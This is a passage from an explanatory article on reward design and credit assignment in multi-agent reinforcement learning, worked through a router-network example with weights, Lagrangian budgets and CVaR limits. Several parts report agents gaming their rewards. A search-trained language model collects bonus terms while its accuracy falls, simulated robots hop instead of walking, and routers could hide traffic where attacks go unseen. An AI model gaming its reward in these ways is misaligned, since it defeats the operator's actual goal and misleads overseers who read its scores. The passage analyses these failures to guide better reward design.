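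Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to networks in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for V2X Resource Allocation*, training vehicles to share radio channels. On the hardest task, the best actor-critic method (the family that includes MAPPO) beat the best value-based method (the family that includes VDN and QMIX) by 42%. Independent PPO, in which each agent learns from its own observations without a central critic, was a strong competitor. The biggest difficulty was coping with new arrangements of vehicles, which lowered scores by up to 59 percentage points, and dividing credit better wouldn't necessarily help with that.

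*Certifying cooperation* (2026) reports a different ranking. In its tasks, where agents must reach an exit alive, VDN came first and QMIX last in all five settings, with MAPPO fourth of five. QMIX and MAPPO failed in opposite ways. QMIX agents were passive, and 68% of their episodes ran out of time, while 94% of MAPPO episodes included a death. A designer who looked only at the exit rate would miss this difference, but an operator might care a great deal whether routers fail by doing too little or by taking too many risks.

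These comparisons change the whole algorithm, so they can't isolate the effect of credit. Moghaddasi kept MAPPO and changed only the feedback. The test was a simulated wildfire fought by eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft). The simulator can return to any moment and replay one step with the same random events but without a given agent's firefighting. Moghaddasi trained eight teams with each kind of feedback and tested them on 30 new fires. The score measures how much burned and for how long.

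| Feedback | Burn score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Shared reward | 26.6% |
| Local reward for firefighting near the flames | 24.7% |
| Difference reward from replays | 20.9% |
| Credit from a COMA-style critic | 27.0% |

The difference reward beat each of the others in all eight paired runs. Both replays had to use the same random events. When the events were independent, the variance of the credit was 934 times as large, and nearly half the credits were negative, even though firefighting can never increase the fire in this simulator.

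Moghaddasi also investigated why the COMA-style credit didn't help. Half of the teams trained on it had stopped learning because of a limit built into their policies, but removing the limit didn't improve the results. The critics accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the team's returns, which is good by the usual standard, but their credits were 9 to 42 times too large when Moghaddasi checked them by replaying individual actions to the end of the episode. The critics also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for a hand crew, a bulldozer and an aircraft.

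In a firefighting task, a critic can predict returns well from the fire's severity, because the fire affects the return far more than any one agent does. The same could happen in a network where rare attacks account for most of the variation in the reward. The critic might predict a low return accurately but attribute it to the wrong router.

### Credit when there are several objectives

Yliniemi and Tumer, in *Multi-Objective Multiagent Credit Assignment Through Difference Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2014), asked whether difference rewards still help when there are two objectives. They compared local, global (shared) and difference rewards, and combined the objectives with either a weighted sum or a product. They called the product a hypervolume reward because multiplying two scores gives the area of a rectangle.

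Their first task was another bar problem. A hundred agents of two types chose among seven bars, each with an ideal capacity of 5, and the objectives were comfortable attendance and an even mix of types. Over 30 runs, agents with local rewards did badly because they all crowded into whichever bar was emptiest. Agents with the global reward improved slowly. Agents with the weighted sum of difference rewards did best, and nearly reached their final performance after 1,500 of 15,000 episodes. Every result from local or global rewards was worse on both objectives than some result from difference rewards.

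The researchers then reset 20 of the trained agents and retrained them with local rewards. Teams trained on the global reward did far worse afterwards, while the team trained on the weighted sum of difference rewards lost 98.4% less of its hypervolume than they did.

In the second task, 50 robots moved a load to a goal, with speed and low effort as the objectives. The product of difference rewards did best. The weighted sum of difference rewards did only about as well as the product of global rewards, so how the objectives were combined mattered as much as how credit was divided among the robots.

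The product has a theoretical drawback that the weighted sum lacks. Yliniemi and Tumer calculated the credit for each objective and then multiplied the credits, which isn't the same as calculating the credit for the product. Suppose the team would score 0.6 and 0.4 on two objectives without an agent. One action raises the scores to 0.8 and 0.5, and another raises them to 1.0 and 0.41. The second action gives the team the higher product, 0.41 instead of 0.40. But the agent's credit is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for the first action and 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 for the second, so it would learn the first. The product still worked well with the robots, so a reward can work well without guaranteeing that the action with more credit is better for the team.

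The D_MO operator avoids weights by giving credit for the whole Pareto front. Thakar, Dixit and Tumer, in *Multi-Objective Credit Assignment for Multiagent Systems*, use it in an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of teams and builds new teams from the best parts of old ones. The credit of one agent's policy is:

D_MO = H(front) − H(front with that policy replaced by a default)

H is the hypervolume, which with two objectives is the area between the front and a reference point chosen to be worse than any policy. In the two-link example, with a reference point of 0 Mbps and 12 incidents a day, "never fast", "selective" and "always fast" together cover an area of 780. If replacing one router's policy with the default lowers the throughput of "selective" from 85 to 70 Mbps, the area falls to 720, so that router's policy receives a credit of 60.

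No weights could select the lowered "selective" policy, but it still adds 120 to the area covered by the other two, so an algorithm that uses D_MO favors keeping it. Changing the units of throughput multiplies every area by the same number, so it doesn't alter the ranking. But the area a policy adds depends on the reference point. "Always fast" adds 30 if the reference point has 12 incidents, and 150 if it has 20. Thakar and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity, and add that the time needed to calculate hypervolume grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

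In tests of D_MO, teams of ten simulated rovers earned rewards for observing two types of target. In an environment with plentiful rewards, D_MO did worse than a simpler signal that gave every policy in a team the hypervolume of the whole front. In a larger environment with sparse rewards, D_MO was slightly ahead. Both beat a standard evolutionary algorithm with no credit for individual agents. *Towards Multiagent Coordination under Multiple Objectives and Sparse Rewards* (Thakar, 2026) reports improvements of up to 20% in sparse-reward tests from a 2025 paper on the method. In one example, teams trained with D_MO found the most valuable targets, which counted only if several rovers observed them together.

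How an algorithm uses the credit also matters. In a 2015 abstract listed by Oregon State University, Yliniemi and Tumer warn that adding difference rewards to a standard evolutionary algorithm can bring large benefits or "destroy system performance", depending on where the calculation uses them.

Learned credit assignment has worked better in some tasks with several objectives than it did in the wildfire. Xia and Herrmann trained a COMA-style critic with a separate prediction for each objective, on four tasks in which two or three agents balanced their main goal against energy use. Their method's Pareto fronts had 9% to 23% more hypervolume than those of a MAPPO-style method. The lead was only 4% to 15% over a PPO method whose critic also received the agents' actions as input, so part of the gain came from giving the critic that information. With so few agents, each one has a large effect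 on the result, which may make its contribution easier to learn than in the wildfire.

### Better credit for a badly chosen sum

Any mistake in G carries over to the difference reward. Suppose the operator of the three-router network still thinks an incident is worth 5 Mbps, but the designer sets the penalty at 15. With "drop the packet" as the default, a stream on an uncongested risky link now earns 40 − 15 × 2 = 10, while a stream on the protected link earns 20. All three routers learn to avoid the risky link, and a less noisy signal only makes them learn this sooner. The team then delivers 60 Mbps instead of 100. The credit is accurate and the routers cooperate perfectly, but at the operator's 5 Mbps per incident, the result is worth 60 when it could have been worth 80.

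Yliniemi and Tumer saw this with their robots. Their successful runs began with all the weight on moving the load and gradually shifted it towards saving effort. When the early weights favoured saving effort, the robots learned to do nothing, and the load never reached the goal.

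## Choosing weights and checking what they reward

Accurate credit cannot correct a badly weighted sum, so designers need a good way to choose the weights. They usually guess the weights, train the agents, watch what they do, then adjust the weights and train again. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on self-driving cars and corresponded with some of the researchers. All eight groups that described how they had designed their rewards had started with a weighted sum and changed its weights or terms by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

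### What trial and error produces

Trial-and-error reward design also happens outside driving. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners of reinforcement learning, and 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

The researchers then watched 30 people with training in the field, mostly graduate students, design a reward in a one-hour session. The task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal was to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. The reward had four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

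Even so, 53% of the participants submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for some positions of the food and water. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 0.3 for being only hungry. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, because the agent keeps collecting 0.3 points, even though each number looks sensible by itself. Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by judging how good each situation was by itself. A network designer makes the same mistake by giving a router a small bonus for every step with an empty queue, since the router can collect the bonus by refusing traffic.

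Trial and error can also fit the reward too closely to one learning method. In a study by Booth and colleagues, 22 participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had earlier tried a reward that, with at least one of three standard algorithms, did much better than the one they submitted. The researchers also ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them did the task. When they changed the discount factor or the learning rate, the new ranking was barely correlated with the old one (0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means the same order). These results come from one small task, but they suggest that a team should recheck its weights whenever it changes the training settings.

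Knox and colleagues accept trial-and-error reward design in two cases. A designer may tune extra rewards that only speed up learning, if they are separate from the real goal. A designer may also change the reward after watching the agents, if the designer learned something from their behavior about what the operator wants.

### Asking the operator

A better procedure is for the designer to ask the operator about trade-offs before any training, such as "What is the most Mbps you would give up to have one fewer incident a day?" An answer of 5 means the exchange rate is 5 Mbps per daily incident.

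With more than two terms, the designer can ask more questions than the weights require and check that the answers agree. Suppose the operator would also give up 2 Mbps to cut latency by 10 milliseconds. One incident should then be worth 25 milliseconds. If the operator, asked directly, says 60, at least one answer is wrong or the exchange rate isn't constant. The designer can test the second possibility by asking about different starting points. If the operator would give up 2 Mbps to go from one incident to none, but 10 Mbps to go from ten to nine, no fixed weight can represent both answers.

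People often find it easier to compare each quantity with money than with another technical quantity. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in a currency, so the terms can be added without further weights. They were surprised by how many outcomes already have a price. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If an average incident costs the operator $2,000 and 1 Mbps of throughput is worth $400 a day, the exchange rate is again 5 Mbps per daily incident.

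### Scoring runs before training

The designer can next write down a few runs that the operator would clearly call good or bad and calculate their scores by hand. This table shows the scores for the two-link network, using invented days and a penalty of 5 Mbps per incident.

| One day on the network | Throughput | Incidents | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Selective" on a normal day | 85 Mbps | 6 | 55 |
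| The same, but packets wait 2 seconds in queues | 85 Mbps | 6 | 55 |
| Everything on the protected link | 40 Mbps | 0 | 40 |
| The routers refuse all traffic | 0 Mbps | 0 | 0 |
| The routers stay on the risky link during a wave of attacks | 90 Mbps | 25 | −35 |

The order is mostly right, but the first two days score the same even though any operator would prefer the first, so the reward needs a latency term. The same check would reveal if throughput had been mistakenly reported in Gbps, because "selective" would then score about −30 and refusing all traffic would score 0.

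Published rewards often fail this kind of test. Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. They could calculate both scores for nine of the driving rewards, and seven gave the crash the higher score.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested a way to summarise many such comparisons in one number. An expert looks at pairs of runs and picks the better one in each. If there are no ties, the coefficient is:

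(pairs the reward ranks as the expert does − pairs it ranks the other way) / all pairs

The agreement score ranges from 1 for complete agreement with the expert to −1 for complete disagreement. A reward that matches the expert on 12 of 15 pairs and disagrees on the other 3 scores (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. Computing the score requires no training, so a designer can see the effect of a new weight immediately.

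The researchers asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights for Lunar Lander, a task in which a simulated spacecraft should land on a pad. All 11 could see the total reward for each run in 15 pairs of runs, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The six also reported a 30% lower mental workload, but they still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

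The group had only five people. Its reported average of 20%, with a standard error of 20 points, is possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four people's rewards almost never did. One more working reward would have doubled the average. Muslimani and colleagues also had a program fit the weights to 148 of the expert's choices, which gave a success rate of 70%. The simulator's standard reward achieved 100%, so agreement with an expert on a sample of runs doesn't guarantee a good reward.

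### The risk tolerance a reward implies

Knox and colleagues' most useful test converts a penalty into a level of risk that people can judge. It compares a safe default with a gamble that may succeed or fail, and finds the chance of success, p, at which the two have equal scores:

score of the default = p × (score if the gamble succeeds) + (1 − p) × (score if it fails)

Suppose a parked car scores 0, a completed trip scores 100 and a crash halfway scores −50. Then p is one third, so a car that crashes on fewer than two trips in three scores higher on average than one that stays parked. If each trip is 10 km, the break-even rate is one crash for every 10 km driven.

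Even the strictest of the nine driving rewards would favour driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers do. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

In the two-link network, the safe default is the protected link, which scores 40 for an hour of use. An hour on the risky link scores 100 without an incident. One incident costs 5 Mbps for a whole day, or 120 Mbps for an hour, so an hour with an incident scores −20. The two links tie when:

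40 = 100p − 20(1 − p), so p = 0.5

Full use of the risky link gains 60 Mbps, so with a charge of w Mbps per daily incident, it breaks even at 60/w incidents a day. At the charge of 5 Mbps, the link is therefore worth using all day under this reward as long as it causes fewer than 12 incidents a day, or one every two hours.

| Charge per incident (w) | Incidents a day at which the two links tie |
|---|---|
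| 2 Mbps | 30 |
| 5 Mbps | 12 |
| 7.5 Mbps | 8 |
| 15 Mbps | 4 |

The designer can now ask, "Would you keep using this link at 11 incidents a day?" An operator who would give it up at 8 needs a charge of 7.5 Mbps, not 5. But 7.5 Mbps is also the switch point between "selective" and "never fast", so the routers could learn either. The operator should reconcile the two answers before anyone trains a router.

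The test is even more helpful for rare events. If a breach loses 30,000 points and using a link gains 60 points an hour, the loss and the gain cancel out at one breach every 500 hours, or about every three weeks. Few operators could judge whether 30,000 points is the right penalty, but most could say whether that breach rate is acceptable.

A realistic penalty may stop agents from learning the task at all. A car that still drives badly will correctly learn to stay parked, just as routers with inexperienced partners learn to avoid a relay. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better policy, or with a small penalty that is raised to its true value as the agents improve. If the penalty is raised this way, the designer should judge the finished agents only at the true value.

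### Sweeping the weights

The operator's answers are never exact, so the designer also needs to know how close the chosen weight is to a switch point. In a real network nobody has a list of the possible policies, but a few training runs can find the important ones.

Suppose the designer trains the routers at w = 2 and gets "always fast", then at w = 9 and gets "never fast". The score lines of these policies, 100 − 10w and 40, cross at w = 6. The designer trains there next and gets "selective", which scores 49 while the other two score 40. Its line crosses that of "always fast" at w = 3.75 and that of "never fast" at w = 7.5. If training at those two weights produces nothing better, and every run has found the best policy for its weight, then no other policy is better at any weight between 2 and 9, and five runs have located both switch points. The operator's 5 could be up to a third too high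 or too low without changing the best policy.

The designer should save the throughput and incidents of every trained team, because these are enough to calculate its score at any other weight. This makes it easy to check the training itself. Suppose the routers trained at w = 5 deliver 80 Mbps with 9 incidents, for a score of 35. The "never fast" team from w = 9 scores 40 at w = 5, so the training at w = 5 missed a better policy, and changing the weight would be the wrong response.

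*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a reward for syntax, meaning and practical quality to train language models to write process models (structured descriptions of workflows). When syntax's share of the weight rose from a third to 60%, the syntax score fell from 0.926 to 0.662.

With perfect learning, raising the weight on syntax could not have lowered the syntax score. If the model trained with equal weights was the better of the two under those weights, it is also better under the new weights, which only add credit for syntax, where it is ahead. If it was worse under equal weights, the equal-weight training had missed a better model. Either way, the learning fell short, as long as the reported scores match the terms in the reward. The paper suggests that the uneven weights made training unstable, and the scores of a second language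 model partly followed the weights. A designer who looked only at the first language model's syntax score might have raised the weight again.

### Logging terms and keeping a measure outside the reward

During training, the designer should record each term separately, in its original units, because the total doesn't show which terms produced it.

The designer also needs at least one measure that isn't in the reward, like the count of compromised computers that Bates and colleagues used to compare network defenders. For routers, staged attacks are a good choice because the operator knows the true number. The reward can count only the incidents that monitoring detects, so routers can raise their score by moving traffic to places where attacks go unnoticed. If they did this, the incident term would improve while the staged attacks succeeded more often.

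An outside measure becomes less independent each time the designer uses it to adjust the weights. Holding back some attacks and traffic patterns for a final test reduces this problem.

### When a language model does the tuning

Language models can now do much of this work by writing a reward as code, training agents on it and revising the code after looking at the results. *A BIRD's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such systems on simulated robots. A search usually trained 40 policies over five rounds. Later rounds brought less and less improvement, according to the paper probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and the later rounds mainly changed their coefficients.

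The searches improved the robots' performance but did not recover the reward that came with the simulator, which the paper calls the reference reward. On ten arm-control tasks, the researchers measured the distance between the searched reward and the reference reward for 40 combinations of method and task. From the first round to the last, the distance shrank significantly in one combination and grew in ten.

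The reference reward was itself a poor measure of behaviour on some tasks. Of 67 policies trained to make a humanoid robot walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and both human raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether learning was to blame, the researchers wrote two simple programs by hand. One made the robot hop while facing backwards and the other made it rock in place, and both scored about as well as the trained policies. The study is small, and the raters were two of the researchers, but the hopping robot was clearly not walking. Searching further for better weights would not help here, because the reference reward used to judge them also rewards the wrong behaviour.

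Human checks also had limits. Raters' judgements of whether a robot had completed its task matched the benchmark closely for simple arm movements (a correlation of 0.78) but weakly for the humanoid (0.26), where success depends on factors such as speed that are hard to judge from video. One assistive robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch while pressing on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Network security has the same difficulty, because a successful intrusion may look like ordinary traffic.

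*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian et al., 2025) applied a similar method to a racing game. After each round, a language model received the history of every weighted term and a person's comments on the best agent. All ten searches produced agents that stayed within limits on collisions and leaving the track, and three finished ahead of GT Sophy, a champion-level agent with a reward designed by experts. When another language model replaced the person, only three of the ten stayed within the limits.

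The researchers then tested whether the weights alone explained the poor results. They refitted the weights of the final rewards from two unsuccessful searches to match the reward from the best search. Over a set of recorded races, the refitted rewards correlated almost perfectly with the best search's reward. One retrained agent improved, while the other finished in better positions but had more collisions and still performed worse than the agent trained with the best search's reward.

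In the two-link network, for example, suppose every recorded day has 5 incidents. Rewards that charge 1 and 5 Mbps per incident then differ by exactly 20 points every day and correlate perfectly. But "always fast" is the best policy under the first and "selective" is the best under the second. A match on recorded behaviour is weak evidence of a match on behaviour missing from the recordings, and training tends to find such behaviour.

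The alignment coefficient has a similar limit. Ma and colleagues used it to discard unpromising rewards before training, but found that it reliably predicted the better agent only with about 100 comparisons, and they had collected at most 40 in their searches.

### Is the fault in the weights or in the sum?

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) argues that retuning cannot fix some failures. Verma trained a language model to answer questions by searching for information. The reward was a weighted sum of five terms: correctness, a bonus for answers supported by the retrieved text, and penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and malformed commands.

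After 500 training steps, the model answered about 26.8% of the test questions correctly. By step 1,000 the training reward had reached about 0.50, but accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. Training later collapsed, and doubling the model's maximum output length did not prevent a second collapse. Verma blames the structure of the sum, because the model earns the four supporting terms whether or not its answer is right. On this account, new weights would only change which shortcut the model takes.

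With any positive weight on the supporting terms, the best policy may give up some correctness to score higher on them, but the weights limit how much. If the supporting terms together can vary by at most 1 point and their weight is 0.05, the best policy can be at most 0.05 below the highest possible correctness, because the supporting terms can't make up for a larger loss.

Verma's experiments don't show how much retuning the weights could have achieved. Removing all four supporting terms, which is equivalent to setting their weights to zero, led to a different collapse in which the model searched far too often. None of the listed comparisons kept the sum and tried smaller positive weights. The measured 6.9-point fall in accuracy also calls for some caution, because two evaluations of a later version of the model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and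 Verma has not found out why they differ.

Verma's solution is a gate that reduces the supporting terms when the answer is poor:

reward = correctness + gate × (supporting terms)

The gate is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a fully correct one. Verma reports that the gate stopped the model from gaining reward by becoming less accurate, but warns that it doesn't work if the model is almost never right, because the gate is then almost always 0.

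The weights still matter with a gate. If the supporting terms are worth up to 1 point, a fully correct answer that earns none of them scores 1. An answer that is 80% correct and earns all of them scores 0.8 + 0.55 = 1.35.

A gate would also be a mistake for the main terms in a network reward. If throughput gated the incident penalty, an attack that stopped all traffic would incur no penalty. Verma's supporting terms are hints about how to find good answers, whereas an operator cares about incidents for their own sake, a distinction Knox and colleagues also make. Trading a real goal for a hint makes the overall result worse, unlike trading one real goal for another at the right exchange rate, which improves it.

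Whether to retune therefore depends on what the checks find:

| Result of the checks | Likely fault | Would new weights help? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator prefers a policy that scores highest at a different weight | Wrong exchange rate or units | Yes |
| The operator's preferred policy doesn't score highest at any weight | It lies in a dent in the Pareto front | No |
| A policy trained at another weight scores higher at this one | The agents missed a better policy | Not reliably; the training needs to change |
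| Two runs have equal scores at every weight, but the operator prefers one | A missing term | No |
| A term improves while the outside measure gets worse | The term is a poor stand-in for the goal | A smaller weight limits the harm, but the term needs replacing |

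## Replacing fixed weights with limits or adjustable preferences

Some operators can't name an exchange rate but can name a limit. In the two-link network, an operator might want as much throughput as possible with no more than B incidents a day on average, where B is the budget. Researchers call this constrained reinforcement learning. The usual method turns the budget back into a weighted sum, called the Lagrangian:

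L = throughput − λ × (incidents − B)

The multiplier λ (lambda) is zero or larger. For any fixed λ, the amount λ × B is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest L is also the best one under throughput − λ × incidents. The multiplier is therefore an exchange rate in Mbps per daily incident, but the designer doesn't choose it. After each round of training, the program updates it:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (incidents − B))

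Here η (eta) is the step size. The multiplier rises when the team exceeds the budget and falls when the team stays below it. Bista describes it as a learned price for breaking the limit.

Suppose the budget is 6, η is 0.5 and λ starts at 0. "Always fast" is the best policy at first. Its 10 incidents exceed the budget by 4, so λ rises to 2 and then to 4. At 4 the best policy is "selective", which has exactly 6 incidents, so λ stops changing. If λ starts at 9, the routers choose "never fast", λ falls to 6, and "selective" is again the best policy. "Selective" is best for any multiplier from 3.75 to 7.5, the same range as for a fixed weight.

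The budget also works after a change of units that would make a fixed weight wrong. If the software reports throughput in Gbps, the right range for the weight becomes 0.00375 to 0.0075, and the updates will reach it as long as the step is small enough.

### A budget between two policies

With a budget of 3 incidents a day, none of the three policies is ideal. "Selective" exceeds the budget, and "never fast" leaves it unused. Using each of these two half the time gives the best average, 62.5 Mbps with 3 incidents a day.

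This mix maximizes the score only when the multiplier is 7.5. At that value, "selective", "never fast" and every mix of the two have the same score. A fixed weight of 7.5 therefore gives the routers no reason to prefer the even mix to using "selective" every day, which would lead to twice the permitted number of incidents.

The updates produce the right average. At λ = 7 the routers choose "selective" and exceed the budget by 3 incidents, so λ rises to 8.5. They then choose "never fast", and λ falls back to 7. Over many rounds, the results average 62.5 Mbps and 3 incidents a day. But a designer who stops training and installs the latest policy gets either 6 incidents a day or only 40 Mbps.

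*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana et al., 2021) shows the same problem with an agent that patrols two regions. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at a hub between them. The right policy is to choose at random between the two moves available at each point. This policy maximizes the weighted sum only when all three places have equal weight, and then every policy scores the same.

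Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by training a policy that takes λ as an input and continuing to update λ after training. They prove that the long-run averages then meet every limit, provided that some policy can meet them all with some margin. The reward falls short of the best possible by at most η × b²/2, where b is the largest possible gap between a measured quantity and its limit. If daily incidents never differ from the budget of 3 by more than 7, the bound is about 12 Mbps at η = 0.5 and 1.2 Mbps at η = 0.05.

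All routers in a team need the same λ at the same time. If one router has 7 and another has 8.5, the first follows "selective" while the second follows "never fast", and the result may match neither policy. A controller could avoid this by broadcasting λ once a day.

### Why the multiplier oscillates in training

Training can oscillate even when one policy fits the budget exactly, because agents take time to respond to a new multiplier. Suppose the budget is 6 and η is 0.5, as before, but the routers respond three rounds late. They stay with "always fast" for five rounds, while λ climbs to 10. They then switch to "selective" and then to "never fast", λ falls to 0, and the cycle repeats every 13 rounds. Incidents average 5.7, which is within the budget, but throughput averages 77 Mbps instead of 85.

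With η = 0.05, λ settles at 4.4 and the routers stay with "selective", but only after exceeding the budget for 22 rounds, up from five.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the delay to the update rule. The multiplier is a running total of past excesses, so it stays high for some time after the agents are back within budget. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) reports oscillation or slow settling in most of the simulated robot tasks tested. To correct this, it adds a term proportional to the current excess, which disappears as soon as the excess does.

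According to Zhang and colleagues, such corrections depend heavily on hand-tuned coefficients that rarely carry over to new tasks. Their method estimates the disturbances that make the cost deviate and compensates for them. It also starts with a budget equal to the agent's current cost and gradually tightens it to the true limit. In benchmark tests, the method reduced the violation rate by up to 74%.

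Some methods learn a separate multiplier for each situation, so that the penalty is larger where danger is greater. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the network predicting these multipliers can wrongly penalise safe areas close to hazards. Routers could similarly learn to avoid a safe link because it resembles a risky one.

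### Budgets for a team of network defenders

Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, tested budgets in CAGE 4, the simulation with five defending agents that Dudman and Bull used. The "safety contract" sets three limits for each episode of 500 steps:

- **Downtime:** at most 50 restorations, because restoring a computer takes it offline.
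- **Firewall changes:** at most 20 actions that block or allow traffic between zones.
- **False positives:** at most 10 restorations when no alert is visible.

Each budget has its own multiplier, with η = 0.01. The constrained agents also have a hard stop, which blocks any action charged to a budget the team has used up. The table compares two constrained systems with an ordinary MAPPO team and some simple policies.

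| Defenders | Average score | Restorations per episode | Episodes over the downtime budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defensive actions | −6,792 | 0 | 0% |
| Random actions | −5,149 | 426 | 100% |
| Simple alert rules | −8,124 | 116 | 100% |
| MAPPO without budgets | −3,979 | 355 | 100% |
| MAPPO with budgets | −6,992 | 15.5 | 0.3% |
| ACD³-GAT (budgets and several other safeguards) | −8,144 | 48.2 | 13.8% |

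The last three rows each cover 600 episodes from three training runs. The budgets clearly changed behaviour, and the change lasted. In two longer runs, MAPPO with budgets broke the downtime limit in 0.7% of episodes, and it never broke the limit in 120 episodes on unfamiliar network layouts. When an attacker learned to exploit each team, the score of MAPPO with budgets fell by at most 476 points, compared with 1,147 for MAPPO without budgets, although this test used only one trained team of each kind.

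But both constrained systems scored worse than doing nothing, which satisfies all three budgets. So a better policy within the limits existed, and training didn't find it. Silva argues that a lower score is acceptable if the team respects the budgets. That justifies scoring lower than the unconstrained team, but not using 15 restorations to score lower than an idle team.

The comparison also can't show how much of the improvement came from the multipliers. A multiplier rises only when average use exceeds the budget, and the hard stop keeps use from going far above it. The hard stop may therefore have caused much of the improvement. Silva lists separate tests of the two mechanisms as future research.

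The violation rates in the table cover only downtime. In a smaller test, Silva combined ACD³-GAT with a program that predicts violations. Only 5% of episodes then exceeded the downtime budget, but 31% exceeded the firewall budget.

### Limiting the worst days

ACD³-GAT averaged 48.2 restorations, just under its budget of 50, but exceeded the budget in about one in seven episodes. This is consistent with the update rule, which controls average use rather than the chance of exceeding the budget.

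A limit on the average can allow rare but severe outcomes. A limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR) restricts these by averaging only the worst cases. For example, the 10% CVaR of daily incidents is the average over the worst tenth of days. A network with 6 incidents every day has a CVaR of 6, while one with 60 incidents every tenth day and none otherwise has a CVaR of 60. Both meet an average limit of 6, but only the first meets a CVaR limit of 10.

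A CVaR limit can reduce throughput a lot. Suppose "selective" has 6 incidents every day. The even mix with "never fast" meets an average limit of 3, but its 10% CVaR is 6. To bring the CVaR down to 3, the team can use "selective" on only 5% of days, which lowers throughput from 62.5 to 42.25 Mbps. The 10% CVaR would still average a disaster on one day in 1,000 with 99 other days, so an operator who fears such a day needs a much smaller tail or a separate rule.

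Silva's results are weak evidence on whether CVaR works. One team used MAPPO and learned only from the worst-scoring episode in each batch of eight. Its average score over its worst tenth of episodes was −6,509, compared with −6,226 for an ordinary MAPPO team, but the ordinary team trained for twice as many episodes. The CVaR team also averaged 430 restorations, which is unsurprising because its worst episodes were chosen by security score, not downtime. In ACD³-GAT, the published formula subtracts a tenth of the worst episode's learning signal, so that episode counts for less, although the stated aim was to emphasise it.

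A more direct approach is to tell the agents how much of the budget they have used. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the cost so far to the agent's state and penalises the agent when it breaks the limit. The method can handle limits on the average cost, the chance of a violation and CVaR. Routers that know how many incidents have occurred that day could use the risky link until the sixth incident and then send everything over the protected link.

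The size of the penalty still matters. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method by Sootla and colleagues with an infinite penalty for exceeding the limit, which rules out any action with even a tiny chance of exceeding it. The 2026 paper uses a bounded penalty instead.

### Putting one goal strictly first

An operator can also rank the goals. In the two-link network, the operator might prefer any policy with at most 6 incidents to any policy with more, and then choose the one with the highest throughput. Unlike a weighted sum, this rule can select the lowered "selective" policy, with 70 Mbps, if the team has to follow the same policy every day.

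A strict ranking allows no trade at the threshold. It prefers 41 Mbps with 6 incidents to 99 Mbps with 6.1, and few operators would agree. The order of the goals also matters less than what the list contains. Silva's added program replaces a rejected action with the one that does best on five ranked criteria:

1. whether it would break a budget immediately
2. whether the predicted chance of breaking the downtime budget is above 5%
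3. the size of that chance
4. the average predicted risk over all three budgets
5. the action's immediate cost

None of these criteria measures the attack, so the program favours harmless actions over useful ones. Over 100 episodes with one trained team, the program raised ACD³-GAT's average score from −8,144 to −7,331, which is still worse than doing nothing.

### Choosing and sharing a budget

People also set budgets by hand, and a badly chosen budget can do as much harm as a badly chosen weight. Silva calls the limits of 50, 20 and 10 stress-test values and recommends testing others, but the experiments use only these. The advantage of a budget is that operators understand its units. A security manager can more easily judge whether 50 restorations are too many than whether a restoration is worth 0.5 points.

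The designer can then use the multiplier to check the budget, because it measures how much throughput would rise if the budget were loosened. With a budget of 3 incidents a day, allowing one more would raise throughput by 7.5 Mbps. An operator who has said that preventing an incident is worth only 5 Mbps should therefore want a looser budget or reconsider that figure.

Some budgets are impossible to meet. Suppose the budget is 3, but even the protected link has 4 incidents a day. The team exceeds the budget by at least 1 in every round, so with η = 0.5 the multiplier reaches 100 within 200 rounds and keeps growing. Throughput then has little effect on the reward, and the routers may learn to refuse all traffic. A designer can prevent this by capping the multiplier at the largest penalty per incident the operator would accept and raising an alarm when it reaches the cap. A budget of zero needs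 the same precaution. Incidents can never fall below zero, so the multiplier can never decrease.

A team's budget also has to cover several agents, and an equal split can meet it without coordinating their choices. In the three-router network, two streams on the risky link deliver 100 Mbps with 4 incidents a day. If the team's budget is 4 incidents a day and the designer divides it equally, each router may use the risky link two thirds of the time. If the routers choose independently, all three use it at once 30% of the time, and average throughput is only 91 Mbps.

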